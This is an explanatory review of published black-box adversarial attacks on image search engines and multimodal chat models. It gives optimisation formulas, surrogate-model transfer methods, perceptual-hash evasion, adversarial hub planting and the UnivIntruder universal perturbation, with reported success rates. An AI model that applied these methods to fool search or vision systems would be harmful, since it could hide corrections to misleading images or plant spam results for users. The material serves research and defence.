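# Black-box adversarial attacks on commercial image search engines and multimodal chat models

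## What is a black-box attack on an image system?

In a black-box attack on an image system, an attacker who cannot see the system's inner workings makes the system misread a picture. The attacker alters the picture slightly, so that people still recognise what it shows but the system takes it for something else. Researchers have tried this on commercial image search engines and multimodal chat models. The search engines, such as those of Google, Baidu, Bing, Taobao and JD, return images similar to an uploaded photo. The chat models, such as the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, reply in text to images as well as text. The product under attack is called the victim system.

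In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) added a faint pattern to a photo of a small monkey behind wire mesh. Before the change, Google and Baidu matched the photo to a monkey, and the chat models GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 described a monkey. Taobao and JD, two Chinese shopping sites, matched it to a safety net, presumably because shops sell netting but not monkeys. After the change, Google returned Wyandotte, a breed of chicken, Baidu returned junglefowl, and Taobao and JD also returned poultry. Claude 3.5 described a young chicken, and GPT-4 described a hen in a cage. The researchers had picked "hen" in advance and computed the pattern without sending any images to these services. They also chose this photo for display, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack works.

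### Perturbations and their budget

The altered photo is called an adversarial image, which is an image that a machine misreads while people still see the original content. The difference between the altered photo and the original is called the perturbation. A digital photo is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has three colour values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255. The perturbation raises or lowers some of these values slightly.

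The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any colour value may change. At ε = 16/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 104 to 136, and a value of 5 may become anything from 0 to 21, since colour values can't go below zero. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so an attacker may change all 150,528 colour values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attack methods, treats 16/255 as common practice.

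Papers often call perturbations of this size imperceptible, which is a slight overstatement. Xu and colleagues tested ten volunteers with expertise in the field on 100 adversarial images at budgets from 8/255 to 32/255. At 16/255, nearly all the volunteers rated the images as normal, but they judged the perturbation invisible in only 64.5% of the samples. At 32/255, most perturbations were visible, but the volunteers' ability to name the object fell by less than 10% over the whole range.

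### The attack as an optimisation problem

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the victim system to take the image for one chosen thing, the target concept. In the monkey case that was "hen". The attacker looks for the perturbation that solves this problem:

minimise ℓ( f(x + δ), t ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Here x is the original image, written as a list of colour values, each divided by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. The perturbation δ is a list of the same length, and i indexes the entries. The victim system f outputs f(x + δ) for the altered image, and t is the target concept. The loss function ℓ measures how far the output is from the target. The first constraint is the budget, and the second keeps every colour value within the range an image file can store.

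An untargeted attack keeps both constraints but increases the loss for the *correct* answer, and any wrong answer counts as success. A universal perturbation is a single δ meant to work when added to many different images. To find one, the attacker minimises the average loss over a large collection of photos instead of the loss for one x.

Attackers usually solve the problem by following the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value changes. The attacker moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Wang and colleagues use steps of 1.6/255, with 10 rounds for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

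NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* works through an example on PaliGemma 2, an open model that answers questions about images. The picture shows a red traffic light, and the question is whether to stop or go. The model first answers "stop". After four steps of the attack, its internal score was 13.1 for "stop" and 11.8 for "go". After eight steps "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty by 13.7 to 5.6. The same procedure could also produce "eject", which is not one of the answers the question offers. A chat model has no fixed list of answers, so the attacker can target any text. In *Chain of Attack*, Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024) therefore define the goal for such models as maximizing the similarity between the model's answer and a reference sentence that the attacker picks.

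NVIDIA's example needs the complete model, because the gradient of f depends on every internal parameter of f. Someone attacking Google's image search doesn't have those parameters. The standard workaround is to compute the perturbation on a public model, called a surrogate model, and then use it on the victim system. This is called a transfer attack.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

For the surrogate to be any use, the attacker needs a way to measure how "hen-like" an image is to a machine. Embeddings supply it. An embedding is the list of numbers, usually several hundred of them, by which a model represents an image or a text. Training arranges these lists so that similar things get lists pointing in similar directions. The standard measure of that is cosine similarity:

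sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The product a · b comes from multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the geometric length of a. The similarity is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0.

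CLIP is a family of public models whose image encoder and text encoder place images and texts in one embedding space. Training on a huge number of captioned pictures moved each picture's embedding close to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP can therefore serve as a classifier for almost anything. To sort a photo, a program embeds the photo and phrases such as "a photo of a monkey" and "a photo of a hen", then picks the phrase whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the photo's.

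An attacker can reverse this process by keeping the phrase fixed and changing the photo step by step until its embedding is closer to that of "a photo of a hen" than to those of the alternatives. The loss in the optimisation problem is then a function of cosine similarities, which the attacker can compute on an ordinary copy of CLIP. The attacker doesn't need a picture of a hen, but can use one and target its embedding instead.

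### The two pipelines under attack

An image search engine typically works in three stages. It first finds the main object and crops the photo around it, or uses the whole photo. It then turns the result into an embedding or a hash, a short code built so that similar images get similar codes. Finally, it searches an index of stored images for the nearest neighbours, the entries with the closest embeddings or codes, and shows them to the user. Based on their tests, Xu and colleagues describe Google, Taobao and JD as detecting objects and returning a box around them with the matches, and Baidu as classifying the whole image. The companies' actual designs may well be more complicated.

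The attacker's perturbation has to survive the crop and any resizing, because both happen before the embedding. The search results also depend on what the index contains. If an image's embedding is close to those of chickens, the search engine returns whichever chicken images the company has stored, which would explain why Google matched one photo to a Wyandotte and Baidu matched it to a junglefowl.

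A multimodal chat model also begins with an encoder. In PaliGemma 2, as NVIDIA explains, an image encoder called SigLIP converts the picture into embeddings, and another layer projects these into tokens, the units in which a language model handles text. The program joins the image tokens to the tokens of the user's question, and the language model Gemma 2 produces an answer from the combined sequence. LLaVA, another open model, also has a vision encoder, a projection layer and a language model, according to Xie and colleagues.

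In a model of this type, the language model receives the picture only through the encoder's output. If that output resembles the output for a hen, only the rest of the image tokens and the wording of the question can indicate otherwise. Search engines and chat models of this design are therefore both vulnerable at the stage that turns pixels into embeddings, and public models like CLIP do much the same thing.

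### What the attacker may know

Attacks differ most in how much access they require. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters and gradients, as NVIDIA did with PaliGemma 2. Companies don't release the parameters of their commercial search engines and flagship chat models, so mostly only the companies themselves can run white-box attacks on those products.

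In a query-based attack, the attacker only needs to send images to the victim system and read its answers. Wang and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, where the system returns a numerical score for each possible answer, from decision-based attacks, where it returns only the final label. In both, the attacker tries many slightly different versions of an image and uses the answers to work out which changes help. This is slow, especially when the system returns only labels.

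Some query-based attacks use the target model's answers to train a substitute for it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked an online classifier to label them, and trained their own network on the labels. They then made new images by shifting the existing ones in the directions where their network's output changed fastest, had the online classifier label these too, and retrained the network. Six rounds of this, each doubling the number of images, gave them 6,400. Although the substitute recognised only 67% of a standard set of test digits, the online classifier misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial images computed on it.

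A no-query attack is a transfer attack that never contacts the victim system before the final attempt. Papers use "black-box" for attacks both with and without queries. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) separates black-box attackers who can send probes from those who cannot, Xie and colleagues note that query-based attacks are sometimes called "grey-box", and Xu and colleagues use "no-box" for attacks without any access to the victim. A no-query attacker can still know a good deal about the victim system. Xu and colleagues assume the attacker knows which labels the system chooses between and roughly what resolution it works at.

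The no-query case matters because sending many queries takes time, often costs money, and can expose the attacker. Xu and colleagues estimate that a targeted attack that sees only labels needs roughly 5,000 to 50,000 queries. The 5,000-query method they cite succeeded in only 36% to 48% of attempts on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Someone uploading one picture a minute around the clock would need about a week to send 10,000. Providers cap the number of requests, many charge for them, and monitoring can catch a stream of near-identical pictures from one account. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that large numbers of queries make an attacker easy to detect, and part of their paper covers ways to send fewer.

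An attacker can avoid these obstacles by doing all the work on a private computer and then uploading one photo. Rate limits don't apply, and there are no failed attempts for the service to detect. But the attacker also gets no feedback, so they cannot correct a perturbation that doesn't transfer. This is a real handicap because transfer rates vary widely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* reports that the share of adversarial images that transfer from one model to another can range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

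### From the first adversarial images to the first commercial victims

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect and coined the term "adversarial examples". They posed an early version of the optimisation problem above: find the smallest perturbation that makes a network assign a chosen label. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a varied set of photos "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps out of 255. Random noise was far less effective. Even when handwritten digits were so noisy that people could hardly read them, the network still got about half of them right. The researchers also found that adversarial images computed for one network fooled others, even networks trained on different data, though success rates varied widely. Images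 made for one small digit classifier caused 20.3% errors in a similar one, but images made for the second caused only 6.6% errors in the first. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a much quicker method that needs a single gradient step, and again found that one adversarial image often fools models of different designs.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on commercial services in 2016. A classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online machine-learning company, misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial digits made with their best substitute, and the same approach reached 96.19% at Amazon and 88.94% at Google. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the Amazon and Google results needed only 800 labels. These results are less alarming than they look, because any wrong digit counted as a success and the perturbation for the MetaMind result was 0.3 on a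 scale from 0 to 1, nearly five times today's usual budget. The researchers had also trained the victim models themselves through the companies' services. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was meant for training on the customer's data, unlike Google Cloud Vision, whose model Google had trained. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, came closer to the present situation. They attacked Clarifai, a commercial image classifier whose model, training data and list of labels they didn't know, and they sent it no queries to build their surrogates. In preliminary tests on five public networks, untargeted images transferred easily, and the networks correctly classified only 5% to 39% of the images made for another network. The perturbations were large, with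 a typical change of about 23 steps out of 255, whereas a budget of 16/255 allows no change above 16. When targeted images were made on a single network, other networks almost never gave them the target label. Liu and colleagues therefore computed each perturbation on several networks at once, reasoning that an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another. They report that both untargeted and targeted images made this way worked on Clarifai.

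## How have image search engines been attacked?

The commercial services in those early tests were classifiers, so the attacker only had to change a label. An image search engine returns a ranked list of images. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, by Li, Ji and colleagues, gives four reasons why attacks on classifiers don't carry over directly. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas the data behind search models usually records only which images are similar. Changing the top answer defeats a classifier, but people using a search engine look at several results, so the attacker has to push all the relevant images down the list. Classifiers generally resize every image to one fixed size, while search models accept many sizes, so the perturbation has to work at all of them. Finally, a classifier may report confidence scores that shift a little with each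 small change to the image, but a ranked list often stays exactly the same, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped.

The researchers sorted landmark photos into clusters, treated the clusters as labels, and ran a classifier-style attack on their own search models. On a model built from ResNet-101, a widely used image network, this attack reduced search quality by 24%, while an attack on the ranking itself reduced it by 68%. The gap was much smaller on a model built from the older network VGG-16, where the two attacks reduced quality by 58% and 64%, respectively.

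Targeted attacks can also fail because the search returns no images. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *You See What I Want You to See*, studied systems that return only images whose hashes lie within a set distance of the query's hash. Unlike a classifier, which must give every image a label, these systems can return nothing, and most possible hashes have no stored image near them. In a preliminary test, targeted images transferred between classifiers about 10% of the time and between hashing models less than 1% of the time.

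The attacker can also choose whether to alter the image a user searches with or one in the index. Someone spreading a doctored photo may want to stop searches with it from leading to the original. Another attacker may want to steer a search towards results they choose. A spammer may want to plant an image in the index that comes up when many other people search.

### Hiding an image from a perceptual hash

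In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) tried to hide photos from Google, Bing, the Russian engine Yandex, and TinEye, which specialises in finding copies of an image. They describe all four engines as relying on perceptual hashing, though they had no inside knowledge of the engines.

The standard algorithm, pHash, shrinks a photo to 32 by 32 pixels and converts it to greyscale. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which represents the picture as a sum of wave patterns of different strengths, from broad shifts between light and dark to fine texture. pHash keeps the 64 broadest patterns, finds their median strength, and creates a 64-bit code by writing a 1 for each pattern above the median and a 0 for each one below. Resizing or compressing a photo mostly affects the fine texture, so the code hardly changes.

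A program compares two photos by their normalised Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that differ between their codes divided by the length of the code. If 20 of 64 bits differ, the distance is 0.31. Researchers who use perceptual hashing mostly set the threshold for a match between 0.1 and 0.4. The method is vulnerable because a bit flips as soon as its pattern crosses the median, so a small change is enough when the pattern starts close to the median.

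Hao and colleagues looked for an altered photo x′ that solves this problem:

minimise D(x′, x) + c · max{ tanh(1 − d(x′, x)/d\*), 0 } over x′

Here x is the original photo and D measures how different the two photos look. For D they used LPIPS, a learned measure that follows human judgement better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does. The distance between the two hashes is d, the distance the attacker wants is d\*, and c sets the balance between the two parts. The second part falls to zero once the hashes are far enough apart. This version has no budget ε, so a single colour value may change by any amount as long as the picture as a whole looks much the same.

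A hash has no usable gradient because its bits jump between 0 and 1, so the researchers estimated one by comparing the loss for two very similar versions of the photo. They cut the number of rounds by 87% by working out the noise on a greyscale copy before doing so in colour.

The first test used a simulated search engine with pHash and a threshold of 0.2. With a target distance of 0.15, which is below the threshold, the attack failed as expected, and the engine still listed the original in its top five for 96% of ImageNet photos. With a target of 0.31, the original disappeared every time. Against four other kinds of hash, the same images hid the original in only 32% to 66% of searches. Stretching the photo slightly, and then moving its hash away from the stretched copy's hash, raised this to between 72% and 84%.

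To test the commercial engines, the researchers used photos of models' faces that already appear on many websites. Google returned an average of 108.5 entries for each unaltered photo. The researchers made the altered photos with a local copy of pHash and checked the search results by hand. In a first trial of the pHash attack with stretching, Google's top ten results still included a true match for all five photos. They then raised the target distance from 0.31 to 0.34, stretched the photos by 24% instead of 10%, and tested 50 photos.

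| Engine | True match in top ten, original photo | True match in top ten, altered photo | Irrelevant results, original photo | Irrelevant results, altered photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Google | 96% | 36% | 11% | 66% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% | 21% | 90% |

Hao and colleagues count an attack as successful when no true match appears in the top ten results. They report success rates of 100% on TinEye and Bing and 64% on Google. The Bing figure is misleading because Bing found a true match for only 17 of the 50 unaltered photos, so the attack can't have caused the other 33 failures. On Google, the attack reduced the share of photos with a true match in the top ten by 60 percentage points. Yandex returned about fifteen times as many images as before the attack. A true match was often still near the top, but among many false ones.

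The test was also a little easier than a strict no-query attack, because the researchers learned from the five-photo trial that they needed a stronger perturbation. The attack also did more than add a faint pattern, since it stretched the photos by 24% and cropped off the surplus width. Some of the effect on the engines may come from the stretch, because Hao and colleagues had tested only a 10% stretch when they confirmed that stretching alone barely changes the hash. They couldn't explain why some photos failed on Google. Neither the number of indexed copies nor the amount of visible noise predicted the outcome.

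One of their examples shows how an attack could hide a correction to a misleading image. In November 2020, a video still of a Pennsylvania election worker copying damaged ballots, as the rules required, went viral with the false claim that the worker was filling out ballots instead of counting them. Someone had cropped out the poll watchers standing nearby. Google returned 160 matches for the cropped picture and TinEye returned 4, and both lists included a newspaper report that explained the scene. The researchers' altered version of the picture cut these numbers to 11 and 0, and a stronger alteration cut both to 0.

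The same trick can protect people's privacy. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?* (Zhuoran Liu and co-authors, 2019) proposes PIRE, which alters a photo so that others can't use it to search for related images. Xiao and Wang also mention a method that stops curious strangers from retrieving private images from a database. They add that most research of this kind assumes full access to the model, which someone protecting a photo from Google doesn't have.

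### One perturbation for many photos on Google Images

Li, Ji and colleagues took on Google Images in 2019 with a universal perturbation. They computed it on neural networks that turn a photo into an embedding, using 1,691 landmark photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. To attack the ranking, they used a standard score for the quality of a ranked list:

DCG = Σᵢ (2^yᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

The relevance of the image at rank i is yᵢ. An image with relevance 3 adds 7 to the score at rank 1 but 2.3 at rank 7, so the score depends mostly on the top-ranked images. The researchers then treated the reverse of the correct order as ideal and adjusted the perturbation to move the ranking towards it.

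On one VGG-16 model, a perturbation computed with photos at a fixed size of 362 by 362 pixels reduced search quality by 26%. Resizing the photos at random during the computation increased the reduction to 64%. An attacker who doesn't know how an engine resizes uploads would presumably want to use random resizing too.

Perturbations transferred much less effectively between different networks than between models with the same underlying network, which differed only in the last step that condenses the network's output into an embedding. Transferred perturbations reduced search quality by 8% to 24% between different networks, compared with 58% to 68% between models that shared ResNet-101 or VGG-16.

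For the Google test, Li, Ji and colleagues sampled 100 photos of landmarks in Oxford and Paris, searched with each photo before and after adding the perturbation, and compared the two lists of results. On average, 62.85% of the images in the first list were missing from the second. In one case, Google's suggested keyword for a photo changed from "monochrome" to "tree". This is a loose measure of success because nobody outside Google knows the correct ranking, and an image that drops out may have been replaced by an equally good one. The researchers also give no figure for harmless changes such as random noise, which would also alter the list to some extent. The test suggests that one fixed pattern can disturb Google's results for many photos, but 62.85% isn't the share of searches that the attack ruined.

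### What queries add: the attack on Bing

Bing has also faced a query-based attack, described in *QAIR* by Li, Li and colleagues (2021), most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba. They assumed an attacker who can upload any image and see the top results, but no labels or scores. The attack succeeds when the top results for the altered image and the original have no picture in common. In their laboratory tests, they compared the top 16 results.

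A bare "yes" or "no" to that question would give the attacker little to work with, so they designed a loss that falls gradually:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ, with wᵢ = (2^(K−i) − 1) / Σⱼ (2^(K−j) − 1)

K is the number of results that count, and wᵢ is the weight of the picture originally at rank i. If that picture is now at rank j, φᵢ equals wⱼ, and if it is no longer in the list, φᵢ is zero. With K = 3, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Before the attack, the loss is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. If the first picture drops to second place and the second disappears from the list, the loss falls to 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, so the attacker knows that the last change helped.

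The attacker first builds a surrogate model from the engine's search results. He uploads any image, then ten of its results, then ten results from each of those, and so on for one more round, which takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 queries. The ranked results show which images the engine rates as more similar, and the surrogate is trained to rank them in the same order. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradient to choose a candidate direction for the perturbation and queries the engine to test it.

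In the laboratory, with a perturbation limit of about 13/255 and at most 200 queries per image, QAIR succeeded on 69% of bird photos, using an average of 93 queries. On two collections of shopping photos, it succeeded about 90% of the time, using an average of 35 queries. Older query-based attacks succeeded on at most 4% of the bird photos, even with up to 10,000 queries each. QAIR did only slightly better than the best transfer attack in the comparison. The first search result showed the right species for 61% of unaltered bird photos. The transfer attack reduced this to 20%, and QAIR reduced it to 16%.

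On Bing Visual Search, the researchers used 1,000 random ImageNet photos and report success for 98% of them, with 33 queries on average. It is unclear whether that average includes a share of the 1,111 queries for a surrogate. Those would add only about one query per photo across 1,000 photos, but an attacker with a single photo would have to make all 1,111. The success rule is also generous, because an attack succeeds if none of the pictures returned is the same as before. In a very large index, a search with a photo of a beagle could return a page of different beagles and still count as a success. Hao and colleagues' rule is stricter in this respect, since they checked by hand whether any copy of the original photo remained.

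These tests of Google, Bing, TinEye and Yandex date from 2019 to 2021 and may not apply to the current engines, because a company can replace its hash or encoder at any time without announcing it. An image tuned to pHash won't necessarily fool a neural encoder, and Hao and colleagues left neural-network hashes to later work. An engine that also uses a language model to write an answer about the photo has the weaknesses of a chat model as well, and none of these studies tested that combination. Xu and colleagues tested Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD more recently, in 2025.

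### Steering a search to chosen results

Removing the correct results from an image search is easier than replacing them with chosen ones. Xiao and Wang attempted the harder task on deep hashing, in which a neural network converts each image into a string of bits called a hash. The systems they tested returned every stored image whose hash differed from the query's in at most five bits, so an attacker has to bring the altered image's hash within five bits of the target's.

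This distance is the same in both directions. If an altered picture of a shoe retrieves pictures of handbags, searching with one of those handbag pictures also retrieves the altered picture, as long as it is in the index. An attacker can therefore use the same perturbation to change his own search results or to insert an image into other people's. Search engines build their indexes by crawling the web, so he may only need to post the picture online. Xiao and Wang suggest that a seller could get his goods into the results for a competitor's product, or that an advertiser could get free exposure.

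The researchers noticed that some pairs of images are much easier to attack than others. These "vulnerable pairs" already lie fairly close together on the surrogate, at a distance of up to 18 bits, so an attacker can find them in advance without contacting the victim system. The researchers also found that perturbations transfer better if they still work after random noise is added, so they searched for perturbations with this property.

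They tested the attack between six networks, with pairs drawn from 500 source photos and 100 target classes of ImageNet. An attack succeeded if the altered image retrieved at least ten pictures of the target class. The average success rate on a different network was 16.85% for vulnerable pairs and 1.82% for other pairs, compared with about 9% to 12% and less than 1%, respectively, for earlier methods. The attack nearly always worked on the surrogate itself, so almost all the failures were failures to transfer. Even these low rates required a perturbation budget of 32/255, at which Xu and colleagues' volunteers could usually see the changes. All six networks also used the same 100 ImageNet classes, whereas someone attacking Google doesn't have Google's data.

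An attacker may also want to hide the real query. In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (2019), Tolias, Radenović and Chum altered a harmless picture so that it retrieves the results for a sensitive one. In the example from the paper's subtitle, a picture of a flower retrieves pictures of a tower.

### Planting an image that answers many searches

Xiao and Wang's planted image appears in searches for one kind of thing, but Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, wanted a single image that appears in almost any search. They built on the known problem of hubs, the few items in an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions that happen to lie close to a great many others and so turn up in searches where they don't belong. An image that an attacker has turned into a hub is called an adversarial hub.

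The attacker collects some typical searches q₁ to qₙ, computes their embeddings, scales each to length 1 and takes the average:

c = (1/n) Σᵢ e(qᵢ) / ‖e(qᵢ)‖

The attacker then alters an image of his choice, such as an advertisement, within the budget to maximize the cosine similarity between its embedding and c.

An image in the middle of the captions can beat the correct answer to a specific search because models like CLIP keep images and texts in somewhat separate regions of the embedding space. In ImageBind, a public model that embeds six kinds of data, a photo's similarity to its own caption averages only 0.311. An image that the attacker has moved towards the centre of the captions has a higher average similarity, 0.392, across all of them.

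Zhang and colleagues tested this with 5,000 photos as the index and 25,000 captions as searches. With full access to ImageBind, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and only 100 sample captions, an adversarial hub became the top result for an average of 21,136 searches, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. The rest of the list changed little, since a single hub takes up only one place. A correct photo came first in 10.9% of searches, down from 48.4%, but was still in the top ten in 79.8%, down from 81.0%.

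An attacker can also limit a hub to one topic. For groups of captions with related meanings, the hub came first in every search on the topic and in 8.6% of other searches. One defence lowers the scores of images that appear in suspiciously many searches. It reduced the general hub's share of first places from 85% to zero, but the topical hubs still came first in 95% of the searches they targeted.

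The results above assume the attacker has the victim's model. Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks without it by computing hubs on three public models and trying them on a fourth. The hub came first in about 76% of searches on ImageBind and on a CLIP model that uses a vision transformer, a common design for image encoders. It came first in only 0.2% of searches on AudioCLIP and 0.1% on a CLIP model built from ResNet-50. The two successes are less impressive because ImageBind contains the first CLIP model's visual encoder, so in both cases the attacker's three models included one closely related to the victim. Zhang and colleagues reply that most real products use a small set of encoders, so an attacker can often guess a similar one. Sending 100,000 queries to the victim instead worked to some degree on all four models, but gave a top result in at most 5% of searches.

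They also tried a no-query attack on an image search application from Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings. The application uses a variant of CLIP that the researchers couldn't inspect, so they computed their hubs on a public CLIP model. The searches were also images, which makes the attack harder because images lie closer to one another than to texts. The index held 200 bird photos, one for each species, and the researchers searched it with 5,724 others. The hub came first in 7.5% of searches and made the top five in 31.7%. A random image would make the top five 2.5% of the time, so the attack clearly transferred. But this was a demonstration application with a tiny index. Large search engines hold billions of images, and for most searches some of those would probably match better than any of the 200 bird photos, so a hub would have more difficulty reaching the top places.

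## Can one perturbation fool search engines and chat models alike?

The attacks on search engines described so far were designed only for search engines. Xu and colleagues, whose monkey-to-hen example appears above, tested one no-query method, UnivIntruder, on both search engines and chat models. UnivIntruder produces a universal perturbation for one target concept. In the commercial tests, they used "hen" as the target for Google, Baidu, Taobao, JD, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

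### What the attacker starts with

The attacker needs one public CLIP model, a public set of images and some words. For the main experiments, the researchers used an open-source version of CLIP and photos from ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet. They removed every category that also appears among ImageNet's usual 1,000, including "hen", so the attacker's images and the victim's have no category in common.

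The words are the name of the target concept and the other labels the victim system might choose. For an ImageNet classifier, these are "hen" and the 999 other labels. CLIP learned from captions and handles caption-like phrases better than bare nouns, so the program puts each name into several templates, such as "a photo of a hen" and "a blurry image of a hen", and averages the embeddings.

The attacker can also define the target with pictures. On ImageNet and two simpler image collections, words worked at least as well as 16 sample pictures per category. Words worked much worse for faces, because CLIP can't match most people's names to their faces. On a set of 83 celebrities, one photo of the target worked better than the person's name, and four photos raised the success rate above 90%.

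### Computing the perturbation

The program adds the same perturbation to 64 photos, measures how far their embeddings are from where the attacker wants them, and adjusts the perturbation to reduce that distance. It repeats this 5,000 times with different photos. The simplest version would increase the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each altered photo and "hen". UnivIntruder makes three changes to that version, each fixing a fault that stops the perturbation from working on other systems.

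One fault comes from the attacker's photos. Suppose they all have a slight blue tint. The optimisation would then produce a perturbation that partly corrects the tint, which is useless on photos without one. UnivIntruder avoids this by comparing changes in the embeddings instead of the embeddings themselves:

D = E_I(x + δ) − E_I(x)

D_t = E_T(t) − E_T(y)

E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders, x is the original photo, δ is the perturbation, t is the target concept, and y is the name of what the photo really shows. D is the direction in which the perturbation moves the photo's embedding. D_t is the direction from y to t, such as from "monkey" to "hen". The attacker wants D to match D_t.

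Suppose the perturbation moves a photo's embedding from (2, 1) to (3, 3), so the difference D is (1, 2). If a blue tint adds (0.5, 0) to both embeddings, they become (2.5, 1) and (3.5, 3), and D is still (1, 2). In a real encoder, a tint won't shift both embeddings by exactly the same amount, so the subtraction removes most of the bias but not all of it.

Another fault is that an image can move towards "hen" and end up even closer to "rooster" or "partridge". A classifier picks the best match, so the image has to be closer to "hen" than to any of the alternatives. UnivIntruder therefore treats the alternatives as negative concepts, which the image should move away from. It computes a direction for each of them in the same way as D_t, and then this loss:

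L = −log( e^s / (e^s + Σⱼ e^sⱼ) )

Here, s is the cosine similarity between D and D_t, and sⱼ is the cosine similarity between D and the direction of alternative j. The fraction in brackets is the probability the surrogate assigns to the target.

If the target has a similarity of 0.30 and two alternatives have similarities of 0.05 and −0.10, the exponentials are 1.35, 1.05 and 0.90, which add up to about 3.31. The target's probability is 1.35/3.31, or about 0.41, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 0.90. If the next adjustment raises the target's similarity to 0.40 and lowers the closer alternative's from 0.05 to 0, the probability rises to 0.44 and the loss falls to 0.82.

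Minimizing this loss pushes the image hardest away from the alternatives it is closest to. The loss rises with an alternative's similarity at a rate equal to that alternative's probability, which is 0.32 for the closer one in the example and 0.27 for the other. With 999 alternatives and equal similarities, the target would have a probability of 0.001 and the loss would be 6.9.

The last fault is overfitting to the surrogate. A perturbation can exploit details of how one CLIP model processes particular pixels, and those details may be different in Google's system. UnivIntruder therefore changes each altered photo at random before passing it to CLIP. It rotates the photo by up to 5 degrees, shifts it and rescales it by up to 5%, flips it half the time, and blanks out three rectangles. A pattern that depends on a few pixels in exact positions stops working after these changes, so the optimisation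 favours patterns spread over the whole image. These patterns are probably also less affected by the cropping and resizing in a search engine.

### What each part contributes

Xu and colleagues removed one part of their attack at a time and tested the rest on public ImageNet classifiers. The perturbation budget was 32/255, and an attack succeeded if the classifier's top prediction was "hen".

| Version of the attack | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ViT |
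|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 78% | 66% | 85% | 63% |
| Without embedding differences | 67% | 45% | 71% | 49% |
| Without negative concepts | 20% | 16% | 25% | 14% |
| Without random transformations | 2% | below 1% | 12% | 6% |

The random transformations matter most. Without them, the attack almost never works on anything but the surrogate. Without negative concepts, it still succeeds 14% to 25% of the time, far above chance with 1,000 labels, so the researchers overstate the result when they call it ineffective. Embedding differences add 11 to 21 percentage points on ImageNet but almost nothing on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. They help more when the attacker's image set is small, presumably because a small set is less varied and so more biased.

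Using CLIP also helps, but it doesn't explain the results by itself. Across seven families of classifiers, UnivIntruder averaged 69.7% with CLIP as the surrogate, 65.0% with ImageBind and 51.5% with SigLIP. Three rival methods averaged only 9% to 28% when the researchers ran them with CLIP.

Reducing the perturbation budget to 16/255 cut UnivIntruder's average on the same classifiers from 69.7% to 30.4%. "Hen" was still among the classifier's top five choices for 68.0% of the photos, so the smaller perturbation often pushed an image towards that label without making it the top choice.

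### The commercial tests

The researchers used the smaller perturbation budget of 16/255 for the commercial services. They added the "hen" perturbation to 100 random photos from ImageNet's validation set and submitted each photo by hand. They gave the chat models the prompt "Please concisely classify what is in this image". They also tried four rival methods that had worked on ImageNet classifiers, using the same budget.

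| Service | UnivIntruder | Best of the four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 12% |
| Baidu | 84% | 23% |
| Taobao | 68% | 16% |
| JD | 79% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 11% |

UnivIntruder's success rate averaged 69% across the seven services, while the rival methods averaged between 7% and 13%. These rates use a generous definition of success. Search engine results count as hits if they show other birds, and chat answers count even if they name the original object as well as the hen.

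That definition probably explains why the commercial services look much easier to fool than public classifiers. At the same budget, the attack made "hen" the classifiers' first choice for only 30.4% of photos. If near misses count, the fairer comparison is with the 68.0% of photos for which "hen" was in their top five, which is almost the same as the commercial average.

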